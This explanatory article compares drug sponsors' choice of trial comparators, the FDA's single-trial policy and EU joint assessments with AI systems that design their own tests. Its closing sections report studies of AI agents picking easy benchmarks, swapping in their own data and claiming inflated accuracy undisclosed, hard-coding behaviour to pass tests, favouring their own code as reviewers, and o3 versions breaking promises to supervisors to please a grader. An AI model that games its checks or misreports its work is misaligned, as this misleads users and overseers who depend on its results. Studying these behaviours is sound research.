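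A single trial with a stricter significance threshold can protect against a chance result as well as two trials can, but not against a problem peculiar to that trial. A second trial doesn't help much if the sponsor repeats the same design fault, such as giving the rival drug at too low a dose.

The FDA never applied the two-trial rule to every drug. Since 1997, the law has explicitly let the agency accept a single trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as results for a related disease. Narayan and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of approvals with at least two pivotal trials fell from about 81% in the mid-1990s to 53% in 2015–2017. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, which covers similar periods, found that trial designs had become less rigorous overall, though the trials lasted longer.

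### One trial as the default

In February 2026, the FDA made one pivotal trial the default for approval. Prasad and Makary (2026) announced the change in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who had criticised PARADIGM-HF's run-in and counted weak control groups in cancer trials, was running its centre for biological products.

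Their main argument is that requiring two trials made sense when companies knew little about how their drugs worked. Companies now often understand a drug's mechanism and can measure its effects on the body, so, they say, a drug that reaches a pivotal trial is less likely to be useless. Their example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug approved in 2001 based on blood counts. Its effect was so large that it later showed up in national death rates.

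They also want to save money and time. They put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million and hope that cheaper development will weaken the industry's case for high prices. FDA reviewers could examine one trial, including its control group, more carefully than two. The agency may still ask for a second trial if a drug's mechanism is unclear, if the outcome is short-term or a surrogate, or if the first trial has a weakness.

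The argument about mechanism depends on how likely a drug is to work before its pivotal trial. The table applies Bayes' rule, assuming that an effective drug has a 90% chance of passing each trial and a useless one has a 2.5% chance:

| Chance beforehand that the drug works | After one successful trial | After two successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 65% | 99% |

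A second trial adds little protection against a chance result when the earlier evidence for a drug is good, but a great deal when the drug is unlikely to work. Prasad and Makary are right about drugs like imatinib, but a plausible mechanism is an unreliable guide to a drug's chances. Doctors had a plausible mechanism for encainide and flecainide, and proof that they suppressed extra heartbeats, but the drugs killed people.

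The change could also affect which drugs companies test. Suppose a trial costs $35 million and a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. By Tetenov's reasoning, testing a useless drug is profitable if approval is worth more than $1.4 billion. If two trials were required, approval would have to be worth about $57 billion, even if the company ran the second trial only after passing the first. Prasad and Makary expect "a surge in drug development", and some of those extra drugs may not have been worth testing under the old rule. The need for confirmatory evidence should keep some of them out, depending on how strictly the FDA applies it.

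Prasad and Makary reply to critics that the FDA also approved unsafe and ineffective drugs under the two-trial default, and that even several trials can lead to the wrong conclusion if they have a poor control group or a dubious endpoint. They are right, and much of the evidence on comparators supports them. But this is an argument for better trials, which the FDA could demand without dropping the second trial.

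Other critics objected to the process. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that former senior FDA officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. BioSpace's *It’s Official* says the change was so controversial that it pushed out at least one high-ranking official. Grossman, a critic in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, points out that the FDA had recently been rejecting drugs because it wanted more evidence.

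The draft guidance that followed in June is more cautious than the article. The FDA describes two main ways to win approval with one trial:

- An ordinary good trial can be enough if strong confirmatory evidence comes from related trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or of similar drugs.
- Without such evidence, the trial itself has to be "highly persuasive". The FDA would typically expect a large and varied group of patients, an important endpoint such as death, and a control group that gets the current standard of care. If there was little reason to expect the drug to work, the usual 2.5% threshold may not be strict enough.

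Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) notes that, under the draft, the FDA may sometimes accept a result that misses the usual threshold. Comments on the draft were due by September 22, according to Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

### What approvals rested on before the change

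By 2024, the FDA was approving most new drugs on the basis of one trial. Narayan and colleagues reviewed the agency's approvals of novel drugs from 2016 to 2024 and published their results in *PLOS ONE* in August 2026. The average number of trials supporting an approval fell from 3.41 to 1.39. In 2016, 59% of the drugs had three or more supporting trials, but by 2024 only 6% did and 69% had just one. One has been the most common number since 2017.

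*Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Agents in 2024*, a separate count by Sanchez, Wright and Agboola for ICER, reports a similar figure. Of 54 drugs approved that year, 72% had a single pivotal trial. For 28%, the pivotal evidence came only from trials without a control group.

Narayan and colleagues can't say why the number fell. A 2016 law encouraged the FDA to be flexible, but companies were also developing more drugs for cancer and rare diseases, for which a second trial can be hard to run. They also can't say whether patients have been harmed, but their senior author called the findings "concerning" because drugs can reach the market without independent confirmation (quoted in KFF Health News, *Many New Drugs Were Approved After Just One Study, Analysis Finds*, 2026).

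They also report that industry's share of studies rose from 45% for drugs approved in 2016 to 80% for those approved in 2024, with a dip to 42% in 2020. The figures cover all 6,763 registered studies linked to the drugs, including many that played no part in approval. Universities often study a drug after it goes on sale, and they had years to study the 2016 drugs but only months to study the 2024 ones. Some of the rise may therefore disappear as independent researchers catch up.

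Trials done after approval matter more if fewer are done before it. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found that many of the studies companies owe the FDA after approval are behind schedule or overdue. RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 news report, describes research in which companies had completed their required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and had made most of the results public. Both findings can be true if companies usually finish these studies but often finish them late. Until a study is finished, doctors prescribe the drug based on the earlier evidence.

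### Approval without a comparison

These safeguards don't usually require a sponsor to compare its drug with the best alternative. The American legal test is whether a drug "will have the effect it purports or is represented to have", and the FDA also weighs the drug's benefits against its risks. Neither American nor European law generally requires a company to show that patients would do better on its drug than on an existing one. Sanchez and colleagues found that 52% of the drugs approved in 2024 had a placebo-controlled pivotal trial.

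Regulators have good reasons not to require every new drug to be better than the old ones. A drug that is no better on average can still help people who can't tolerate the others, and competition may lower prices. If two drugs are nearly equal, proving that one is better could take many thousands of patients. But a regulator could require a comparison without requiring the new drug to do better. Vertex compared suzetrigine with an opioid and didn't show that suzetrigine was better, and the FDA still approved it.

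Regulators sometimes insist on a better comparator. Few would accept a placebo alone where an existing drug saves lives, and the FDA's advisers turned down sintilimab partly because its maker hadn't tested it against other immune therapies. The new expectation that a single persuasive trial should reflect the standard of care may also help, but a sponsor can meet it by giving every patient the standard treatment and then adding either its drug or a placebo. Such a trial shows whether adding the drug helps, but not whether adding a rival drug would help more, which insurers and public health systems often want to know before they pay.

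## Trials and comparisons chosen by someone other than the sponsor

Regulators mostly let sponsors choose what their drugs are tested against. But public insurers and health systems can name the comparison they want before they agree on a price, and public research funders can design and run trials themselves.

### Germany's named comparators

Since 2011 the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), which decides what Germany's public health insurance covers, has named an "appropriate comparator", usually the established treatment, for most new drugs. A company can charge what it likes for the first six months. After that, the price depends on how much benefit the drug adds over the comparator, and a company with no data on that comparison gets a lower price.

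The comparator can be a treatment other than a drug. *Early benefit assessment (EBA) in Germany* lists fampridine, which helps some people with multiple sclerosis walk. Its maker had tested it against a placebo, but the G-BA asked for a comparison with physiotherapy.

In *The use of appropriate, inappropriate and no comparators in efficacy trials*, Glaus, Herrle and colleagues (2026) checked how often companies had the data the G-BA wanted for 321 uses of new drugs that the European Medicines Agency approved between 2011 and 2024. The G-BA often divides a drug's patients into groups and names a comparator for each. Companies had used the named comparator for at least one group in 58% of cases, and for every group in only 36%. The share with the named comparator for at least one group fell from 78% for approvals in 2011–2012 to 39% in 2023–2024, while the share with only uncontrolled trials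 rose from 3% to 25%.

Some of these companies may have chosen reasonable comparators at the time, because the G-BA usually names its comparator years after a trial begins, when the standard of care may have changed. However, Glaus and colleagues didn't check doses, so they would still have counted a trial with the right drug at the wrong dose as a success. Germany's price penalty applied throughout the period and didn't prevent the decline, though it may have slowed it.

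Payers also have an interest in the answer, because they save money if a new drug shows no advantage or the comparator is cheap. According to *Requirements for benefit assessment in Germany and England*, the G-BA must follow medical evidence when it picks a comparator, but the rules also include an "efficiency principle". It doesn't always pick the cheap option. For the heart drug ticagrelor, it named aspirin alone for one group of patients and aspirin plus prasugrel, a newer drug, for another.

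### One list of questions for Europe

The European Union (2021) extended this idea to all its members in a regulation on "joint clinical assessment". The rules have applied to new cancer drugs and to gene and cell therapies since January 2025. Drugs for rare diseases follow in 2028 and the remaining new drugs in 2030. An assessment goes through four steps:

1. Each country says which patients, comparators and outcomes it needs to know about. Assessors from two countries merge the requests into one list of questions.
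2. The European Commission sends the list to the company, which has about 100 days to submit its evidence.
3. The assessors report how the drug compares on each question and how certain the result is. The company may correct factual errors but may not comment on the results.
4. Each country must give the report "due consideration", then decides for itself whether the drug is worth paying for.

The company therefore no longer chooses the questions, but it receives them around the time it applies for approval, when its main trial has usually finished. If that trial used a different comparator from the one in the questions, the company can only look for an indirect comparison through other studies, as ICER did for suzetrigine and ibuprofen.

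Companies also worry about the number of questions. D'Oca, Darquennes and colleagues (2025), in *European Joint Clinical Assessment PICO Scoping Process*, simulated the first step for a lung cancer drug and got 67 questions. They work for the drug company MSD, which has a reason to want shorter lists. The real lists have so far been much shorter than 67.

### What the first assessments found

The European Commission's *Joint Clinical Assessment report on tovorafenib (Ojemda)* (2026) came out in June and concerned a drug for a childhood brain tumour. Reports on two lung cancer drugs followed in July:

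| Drug | Questions | Answered by a randomised comparison | Indirect comparison only | No accepted comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tovorafenib | 8 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Lurbinectedin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tarlatamab | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

The companies' trials lacked the requested comparison for 12 of the 16 questions. This is weak evidence about drugs in general, because half of the questions concern tovorafenib.

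Tovorafenib's main trial had no control group. Only one question got any answer, and for that the drug's maker, Ipsen, reweighted the trial's patients to resemble those in a study of another treatment. Value & Outcomes Spotlight's *From Implementation to Evolution* reports that the reweighted data held only as much information as data from fewer than seven patients. Walker and McCool report in *First EU Joint Clinical Assessment report exposes challenges in generating comparative evidence* that Ipsen said much of the patient population had no clearly established comparator. That is a fair point about a rare childhood tumour, but doctors still don't know how the drug compares with the treatments they already use.

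Lurbinectedin did much better because its maker had tested the drug plus an immune therapy against that immune therapy alone, which was the comparison the countries had asked for.

The tarlatamab trial shows that a company can have the right comparator and still analyse the comparison badly. Before randomisation, doctors chose which of three older drugs each patient would get if assigned to the control group. The assessors rejected an analysis that compared all the tarlatamab patients with only the control patients who got topotecan, one of the three drugs. Doctors may have picked topotecan for a particular kind of patient, and the two groups might then differ. According to pharmaphorum's *The EU Joint Clinical Assessment in practice*, the assessors instead compared only the patients in each group whose doctors had chosen topotecan in advance. This kept the comparison fair but left fewer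 patients in it.

Walker writes in *Second and third Joint Clinical Assessments published* that the lung cancer reports address all the countries' questions. That description is generous in the case of tarlatamab, because the assessors thought its four indirect comparisons relied on studies that differed too much from each other.

*Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation* (Barbuto, 2026) reports that the Commission had started 18 assessments, completed one and discontinued three by late June 2026. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that assessors stopped work that month on a melanoma therapy because its developer hadn't answered a request for information. They had found gaps in the evidence across 13 questions. The developer was the Netherlands Cancer Institute, so the problem isn't confined to drug companies.

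It is too early to say how much the EU's joint clinical assessment reports will affect prices. Ireland was the first country to complete a national review using one. That review, described in NCPE's *First National Assessment of a drug with an EU Joint Clinical Assessment*, covered a gene therapy whose joint report relied on indirect comparisons. In Germany, the first national assessment of tovorafenib was stricter than the European one and rejected Ipsen's indirect comparison altogether.

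### CATIE

A public body that runs its own trial can choose the comparator, as the NHLBI did with CAST. The US National Institute of Mental Health did this for schizophrenia in the early 2000s, when companies' trials of the newer antipsychotics were producing conflicting results. Its trial, CATIE, compared four of those drugs with perphenazine, a drug from the 1950s. Most of the nearly 1,500 patients had been ill for years. The primary endpoint was how long they stayed on their assigned drug, which reflects both how well the drug works and how well patients tolerate it.

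About three-quarters of the patients stopped taking their assigned drug within 18 months. Olanzapine did best, with 64% stopping, but it also caused the most weight gain and other metabolic problems. Perphenazine (75%) did about as well as risperidone (74%), ziprasidone (79%) and quetiapine (82%).

Critics said that the doses had favoured olanzapine. Patients took identical-looking capsules, and doctors who didn't know which drug was inside could prescribe one to four a day. MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* gives the average doses and the doses usually considered equivalent to olanzapine's:

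| Drug | In one capsule | Average daily dose | Capsules a day | Equivalent to olanzapine's average dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olanzapine | 7.5 mg | 20.1 mg | 2.7 | 20.1 mg |
| Risperidone | 1.5 mg | 3.9 mg | 2.6 | 6 mg |
| Quetiapine | 200 mg | 543 mg | 2.7 | 800 mg |
| Ziprasidone | 40 mg | 113 mg | 2.8 | 160 mg |

Doctors prescribed nearly the same number of capsules of every drug, so the difference in dose came from the trial's designers, who had decided how much of each drug to put in a capsule. The designers had no drug to sell, and each manufacturer had advised them on its own product, the safeguard that Heres and colleagues later recommended. The doses of olanzapine's rivals were still about a third lower.

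That probably didn't change the result much. By the same conversion, the average doses of quetiapine and ziprasidone were each equivalent to about 4 mg of risperidone. The pooled dose analysis found that the benefit levels off in that range, so all three rivals were probably close to their full effect.

Olanzapine had another advantage, because 22% of the patients were already taking it when the trial began and some of them were assigned to stay on it. Nobody assigned to ziprasidone was already taking that drug. The designers also kept patients with tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that older antipsychotics can cause, out of the perphenazine group. This could have made perphenazine look better, but the investigators adjusted for it and still found no significant difference between perphenazine and the newer drugs.

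### SINO

A larger trial, SINO ("Schizophrenia in Non-Occidental Participants"), appeared in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* in February 2026. Researchers at 32 Chinese hospitals randomly assigned 3,067 acutely ill inpatients to one of seven antipsychotics for six weeks. *Efficacy and Tolerability of Seven Antipsychotic Drugs in Acutely Ill Patients* (Yue) calls the trial "industry-independent", and Freudenreich (2026), in *Schizophrenia*, says it had no industry funding. Neither paper names the funder, so it is safer to call the trial independent of industry than publicly funded.

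Olanzapine and risperidone reduced symptoms 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points more than aripiprazole, ziprasidone and quetiapine did. They were not significantly better than the two older drugs, haloperidol and perphenazine.

This doesn't prove that the older drugs are as good. Each older drug had only about 250 patients, compared with about 500 for each newer one, because the researchers wanted fewer people to take the older drugs. This makes the margin of error about 22% wider when comparing a newer drug with an older one than when comparing two newer ones. The doctors and patients also knew which drug each patient was taking, although the staff who scored the symptoms didn't.

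The older drugs' disadvantage was clearer in side effects, at least for haloperidol. Psychiatric News' *Are Antipsychotics Equally Effective for Acute Schizophrenia?* reports stiffness, tremor and similar problems in 9% of patients on olanzapine and 8% on quetiapine, but in 26% to 55% on the other five drugs, with the highest rate on haloperidol. Olanzapine again caused the most weight gain.

### Which of the sponsors' claims held up

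Heres and colleagues named their paper after three results that can't all be true. CATIE and SINO can help to sort them out, along with *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, which pooled 78 blinded trials, including CATIE:

| Claim | CATIE (symptoms) | SINO | Pooled trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olanzapine beats risperidone | Yes | No difference reported | Yes, by 1.9 points |
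| Risperidone beats quetiapine | No difference | Yes | Yes, by 3.2 points |
| Quetiapine beats olanzapine | No, the reverse | No, the reverse | No, the reverse by 3.7 points |

The claim for quetiapine failed in every one of these comparisons. The other two claims have some support, though a gap of 1.9 points is very small on a symptom scale that runs from 30 to 210. Neither independent trial gave much support to the makers' broader claim that the newer drugs as a group work better than the old ones.

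Companies sponsored most of the 78 pooled trials, but leaving those trials out didn't change the ranking. Even the trials by aripiprazole's maker showed that olanzapine worked better. This suggests that the sponsors' data were more reliable than their abstracts, as the letter about Heres's study argued. However, pooling can't correct a design fault that the trials share. Clozapine looked no better than risperidone overall, but most of those trials used low doses of clozapine. In the two that averaged more than 400 mg a day, clozapine did better by 6.6 points.

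### Late answers

Independent trials tend to come late, because nobody can compare drugs that aren't yet available. Researchers began SINO as a study of biological markers, more than a decade before publication. Freudenreich regrets that it couldn't include xanomeline-trospium, a new antipsychotic that works differently from the others. He has advised the company that developed the drug and received research funding from it, but his point is sound. By the time the results were published, doctors had been choosing among SINO's seven drugs for many years, and Freudenreich found no surprises in them.

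Cost is a weaker objection. CATIE cost a little over $40 million, not much more than Oostrom's average for a late-stage trial. Americans spent $11.7 billion on the newer antipsychotics in 2005, so the trial would have paid for itself if it had moved 1% of that spending to cheaper drugs. But the agency that pays for such a trial rarely gets the savings.

### Taking design away from sponsors altogether

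Some critics want independent researchers to design every pivotal trial. In *The Truth About the Drug Companies* (2004), Marcia Angell, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, proposed a public institute, funded by a levy on drug companies, that would run trials of prescription drugs. Italy has a small version of this, in which its medicines agency collects 5% of what companies spend on promotion and uses part of the money for independent research. But neither the United States nor the European Union has taken the design of pivotal trials away from sponsors.

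One reason is cost. About 75 trials supported the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2024. At $35 million each, those trials would cost $2.6 billion, and the institute would also have to pay for trials of the drugs that failed.

A levy would also stop the cost of a trial from deterring companies from testing useless drugs, as it does in Tetenov's model. If a shared fund pays, one more trial costs the company nothing, so it might as well submit every drug it has. The institute would then have to guess which drugs deserve a trial. It could avoid this by charging each company for its own drug's trial while keeping control of the design, which seems better than a levy.

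The institute would still know less about a new drug than its maker, and would depend on the maker for advice about dose and side effects. A company whose drug failed could blame the trial's design, much as critics of CATIE did. Companies also have a reason to oppose letting someone else design a test worth billions of dollars to them.

Glaus and colleagues suggest milder changes. Drug labels could state whether anyone has tested the drug against an appropriate comparator. This would correct a common mistake. In a survey they cite, almost three-quarters of American doctors thought FDA approval meant a drug was at least as effective as the alternatives. More payers could also cut the price when a drug lacks this comparison, as Germany does.

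Europe could go further by settling the comparator before the trial starts. Companies can already ask the joint assessors for advice at that stage, but the advice binds neither side. Making it binding would be awkward if the standard of care changed during the trial, and the assessors, who started only seven of these consultations in 2025, would need far more capacity.

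## What AI systems do when they write their own tests

A test that an AI system designs for its own answer can be too easy for three reasons. The system may choose a test that it expects to pass, as a drug company does when it picks a weak comparator. It may run several tests and report only the best result, which resembles publication bias in medicine. Or it may misunderstand the question and make the same mistake in both the answer and the test. Researchers looked for all three in 2025 and 2026, mostly in systems that write software, and found the most evidence for the third.

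### Choosing an easy test

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied two "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can plan experiments, run them and write a paper without human help. The researchers invented a puzzle, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems couldn't have seen it in training. They built 20 benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) of rising difficulty, gave them random names, and asked each system to pick four to evaluate its method. They also listed the best score so far on each benchmark, which was higher for the easier ones.

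Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four benchmarks on the list in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy benchmarks when it could see the earlier scores. It then made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't see the scores.

That resembles a sponsor choosing a placebo, but an easy benchmark isn't obviously the best place to show off a new method, because a high earlier score is harder to beat. The systems also chose benchmarks before running any experiments, and Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems picked ones on which their own methods did well.

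Agent Laboratory seemed just as careless in choosing an accuracy measure. The researchers offered it two equally valid measures and corrupted the test data so that one would give a lower score. In all 20 runs where the prompt listed one particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure, even in the ten where it gave the lower score.

More worrying, the systems sometimes changed the test they had been given. In five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the supplied data or made up its own. Four of those runs reported accuracies of 97% to 100%, although the researchers had put enough wrong labels in the supplied data to limit accuracy to 70% or 80%. The final papers didn't always mention the change. The system may have made it to save time, the reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's log for a similar substitution, but readers would still have been misled.

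### Choosing among the results

The clearest evidence of selection comes from how these systems choose which experiment to report. Machine learning researchers normally set aside a "test set" of problems and use it once, at the end, because choosing a method by its test-set score partly rewards luck.

Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments, ranked from strongest to weakest on the other data. They then reversed the test-set scores, so that the weakest experiment had the best one, and left everything else alone. A system that ignored the test set would have made the same choices as before:

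| System | Picked the strongest experiment: original scores | Reversed scores | Picked the weakest experiment: original scores | Reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 0% | 49% |

Both systems therefore select by test-set results, especially The AI Scientist v2. How much this inflates a published score depends on the size of the test set. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 80% and their chance errors are independent. The best of the five will, on average, score about half a percentage point too high on 10,000 problems, the number used here, and nearly five points too high on 100. The systems can select this way simply because their developers let the selection step see the test-set scores, which the developers could hide.

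Someone who reads only the finished paper is unlikely to notice this flaw. Luo and colleagues had another AI model look for four kinds of flaw, including this one, in a set of projects, half of which were flawed. The model was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Even then, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. The researchers had planted some of the flaws by hand, so naturally occurring ones may be harder or easier to spot.

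Coding agents, which edit and run software with little supervision, also discard bad results by explaining them away. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build 73 software features in two to ten stages each. The agents never saw the results of the hidden tests that checked each stage, so they had to rely on their own tests. In 367 stages, an agent stopped work although its last self-designed test had failed. In 321 of these, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or to an older fault, but it had checked this in only 23 of the 321 by running the same test on the original code.

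Some of these excuses were probably right, since 45% of the stages that ended with a failed self-test passed the hidden tests. But the agents usually hadn't checked whether their excuses were right.

### Repeating the misunderstanding

An AI system can also write a bad test by mistake. In the example of the shop that charges customers twice, suppose the system wrongly assumes that the bank rejects duplicate charges. It won't write payment code to prevent them, and it will write a simulated bank that rejects them. Because of this one mistake, the code passes the test but still charges real customers twice.

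Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five AI models write short programs and kept the faulty programs. The models then wrote tests for the same tasks, either after the faulty code or independently of it. Tests written after the code caught 14% of the faults, while independent tests caught 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

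In the terms used for drug trials, the false-pass rate was 86% when the test followed the faulty code and 75% when it didn't. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers left out programs that failed more than half of a reference set of tests, kept only the hardest fault to detect for each task, and included several small, cheap models. The difference between the two rates is more informative, because the faults were the same in both cases. An earlier study, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), also found that a model can write better tests from the task description alone than from the description plus incorrect code.

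Hiding the code can't fully remove the problem, because a model may misread the description the same way twice. The feature-building experiment suggests this happens often. Wang and colleagues found 239 stages in which the agent had no earlier failure, wrote checks for every stated requirement and passed them, yet failed the hidden tests. They attributed 54% of these failures to faulty logic or a misread specification, and 24% to missed cases or unfinished work.

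The hidden tests seem to have been fair. The first author traced the source of the first failed expectation in 60 of these 239 stages. The specification stated the expectation outright in 34 stages, it followed from the specification in 12, and it followed from the existing code in the other 14. An evaluator who only checked that the agent had tested every requirement would have approved all 239 stages.

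### How much a passed self-test tells an evaluator

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten coding agents on a larger scale. They turned the histories of 140 real software projects into 280 chains of 20 requests, each building on the agent's earlier work. They checked the work on every request with hidden tests taken from those the projects' developers had written. The agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time but only 51% of whole chains. Much of that drop comes from the risk of failure compounding, since a 5% chance of failure at each step leaves only a 36% chance of getting through 20 steps without one.

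The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions and treated a pass as a sign that the work was finished. But a pass was almost worthless as evidence that the work was correct. Of the submissions that followed a passed self-test, 8.3% were wrong, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. A passed self-test preceded 59% of the wrong submissions, and these figures imply that one also preceded roughly 61% of the correct ones.

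Testing could still help the agents, because any mistakes it revealed could be fixed before the final count. The remaining mistakes were mostly ones the tests couldn't detect, so an evaluator learned little from a pass on the last test.

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, 52.9% of stages that ended with a passed self-test also passed the hidden tests, compared with 47.9% of those that ended with a failed one. The comparison includes only stages where some agents ended with a passed self-test and others with a failed one, so differences in difficulty between stages don't explain the small gap. A passed self-test was least reliable when the agent had failed the previous stage. Only 24.5% of those stages passed the hidden tests, and agents almost never noticed the earlier mistake.

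Cuadron and Gupta also had four models write tests from the specification alone, then ran those tests on a correct program by a human and on wrong programs for the same request:

| Model | Tests that passed the correct program | Tests that passed wrong programs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56% | 87% | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 32% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 49% | 0.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 17% | 2.6 |

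A pass is evidence that a program is correct only if correct programs pass more often than wrong ones. On Claude Fable 5's and GPT-5.6's tests, wrong programs passed more often, so a pass would count against a program. This is probably chance, because the results for wrong programs come from only seven to 20 projects per model. The results for correct programs are more reliable. Between 44% and 70% of the tests rejected a correct program, which sponsors' trials seldom do, so many of the tests were wrong without being too easy to pass.

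### Reviewing finished work

Cuadron and Gupta also measured how well the ten models recognise wrong answers, which a model might do well even if it writes poor tests. They asked each model to judge 2,180 finished programs, half of them wrong, without saying who had written them. The models could write and run tests as part of the review. On average, their verdicts were right 53% of the time.

Seven of the models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The three GPT models were stricter but not much more accurate, because they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct programs.

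The strict models were much more likely to accept a wrong program if they had written it themselves. The GPT models each accepted between 68% and 82% of their own wrong programs, compared with between 37% and 52% of other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. Four of the ten models showed no clear difference.

This is the best evidence so far that AI systems favour themselves, but misreading the request the same way twice would produce the same pattern. A model that misreads a request will write a program to match, and when it reviews that program, it will probably repeat the misreading and find nothing wrong. The GPT models also rejected far fewer of their own correct programs. This fits the misreading explanation, since a reviewer that shares the author's assumptions has fewer reasons to object. It would also fit favouritism if the models could recognise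 their own style, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### When the check comes from outside

When Cuadron and Gupta told an agent only that its work had failed verification and gave it one chance to repair it, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from one to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. Starting over without that message didn't help, so the gain evidently came more from the outside information than from the second try. The repairs also broke working features in a few more chains.

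However, an outside test can also fail if the agent can run it as often as it likes. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a library, a set of parts that other programmers could reuse. In six runs, the agents wrote their own tests and had no access to the researchers' 222 tests of how the table should behave. They delivered real libraries, but 33 to 74 of the 222 behaviours were missing or wrong. The agents' tests checked pieces of code separately and hardly covered clicking and dragging. One agent considered testing the table in a browser but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

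In another 12 runs, the agents could run the researchers' tests and see which ones failed, but not how the tests worked. They ran the tests in 11 of the runs and scored 221 or 222 every time. But the tests had to run on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library, and in seven of the runs the agent had written some or all of the behaviour directly into that page. The matching parts of the library were unused or didn't exist. In one of these runs, the researchers disabled the library's code for resizing columns, and all 29 resizing tests still passed.

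The demonstration page's behaviour was, in effect, a surrogate endpoint for a working library, and the agents sometimes improved that behaviour without improving the library. Some did so even though their instructions called the tests an aid, "not the goal" of the work. The agent built on GPT-5.5 did this in all five runs in which it used the tests, and the one built on Claude Opus 4.7 did it in two of six. Eighteen runs on a single task can't show how common this is.

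### When writing tests is the task

AI systems look much better at testing when writing tests is the whole assignment. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 working software projects and asked three coding agents to replace them. They then planted small faults in each project, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and counted how many the tests caught. Claude Code's tests caught 82%, Cursor's 78% and Codex's 72%, while the original human tests caught 63%.

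The agents' lead shrank as projects grew, and on the largest ones Codex only matched the humans. The agents had a single task and no limit on computing, whereas the human tests were those the projects' volunteers had found time to write. Even so, the results are good evidence that poor self-designed tests don't come from a general inability to write tests.

The difference most likely arose because the code in these projects already worked. An agent could write a test that expected the program's current behaviour, and the test would catch any later change. If the program is wrong, the same method produces a test that fails when someone corrects the mistake. Pasternak and colleagues found signs of this in the records of 675 Codex runs. In 11% of them, the agent kept expected results that were faulty or too weak to check anything. In some, it recognised that the program's behaviour was wrong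 but still wrote a test that required it.

In everyday work, agents often don't write tests at all. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined thousands of changes that agents had proposed to real projects. Only half of the proposals that altered a program's code also altered its tests. Among those that did, only 36% of proposals written in Java and 23% of those in Python had tests that ran more of the agent's own code than the existing tests did. For Java, this is partly because the existing tests often covered all of that code already. For Python, agents had usually added tests, but those tests ran other code.

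Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, found that in 1.2 million changes from 2025, agents edited test files more often than other contributors (23% of changes against 13%). When agents changed tests, they were also more likely to add mocks, which are stand-ins for real components such as a database or a payment service (36% against 26%). Mocks are a normal tool and make tests faster, but they behave as their author expects, like the shop's simulated connection that never drops. Neither of these studies measured how many faults the tests missed.

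### Do AI systems want to pass?

A drug company has an obvious motive for designing an easy trial, and training may give an AI system a similar one. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model could learn to do the task well or to produce whatever the grader rewards, and the two look the same as long as the grader rewards good work.

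Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in its training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents according to which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy got documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy then faced a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor:

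| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed wishes made a difference of 16 points in the earlier version and 78 in the later one. As training went on, the models also followed the grader's preference more often in trivial disagreements, such as which style of quotation mark to use in code. This is strong evidence that training can teach a model to respond to its grader's opinion, at least in these versions, which had no safety training.

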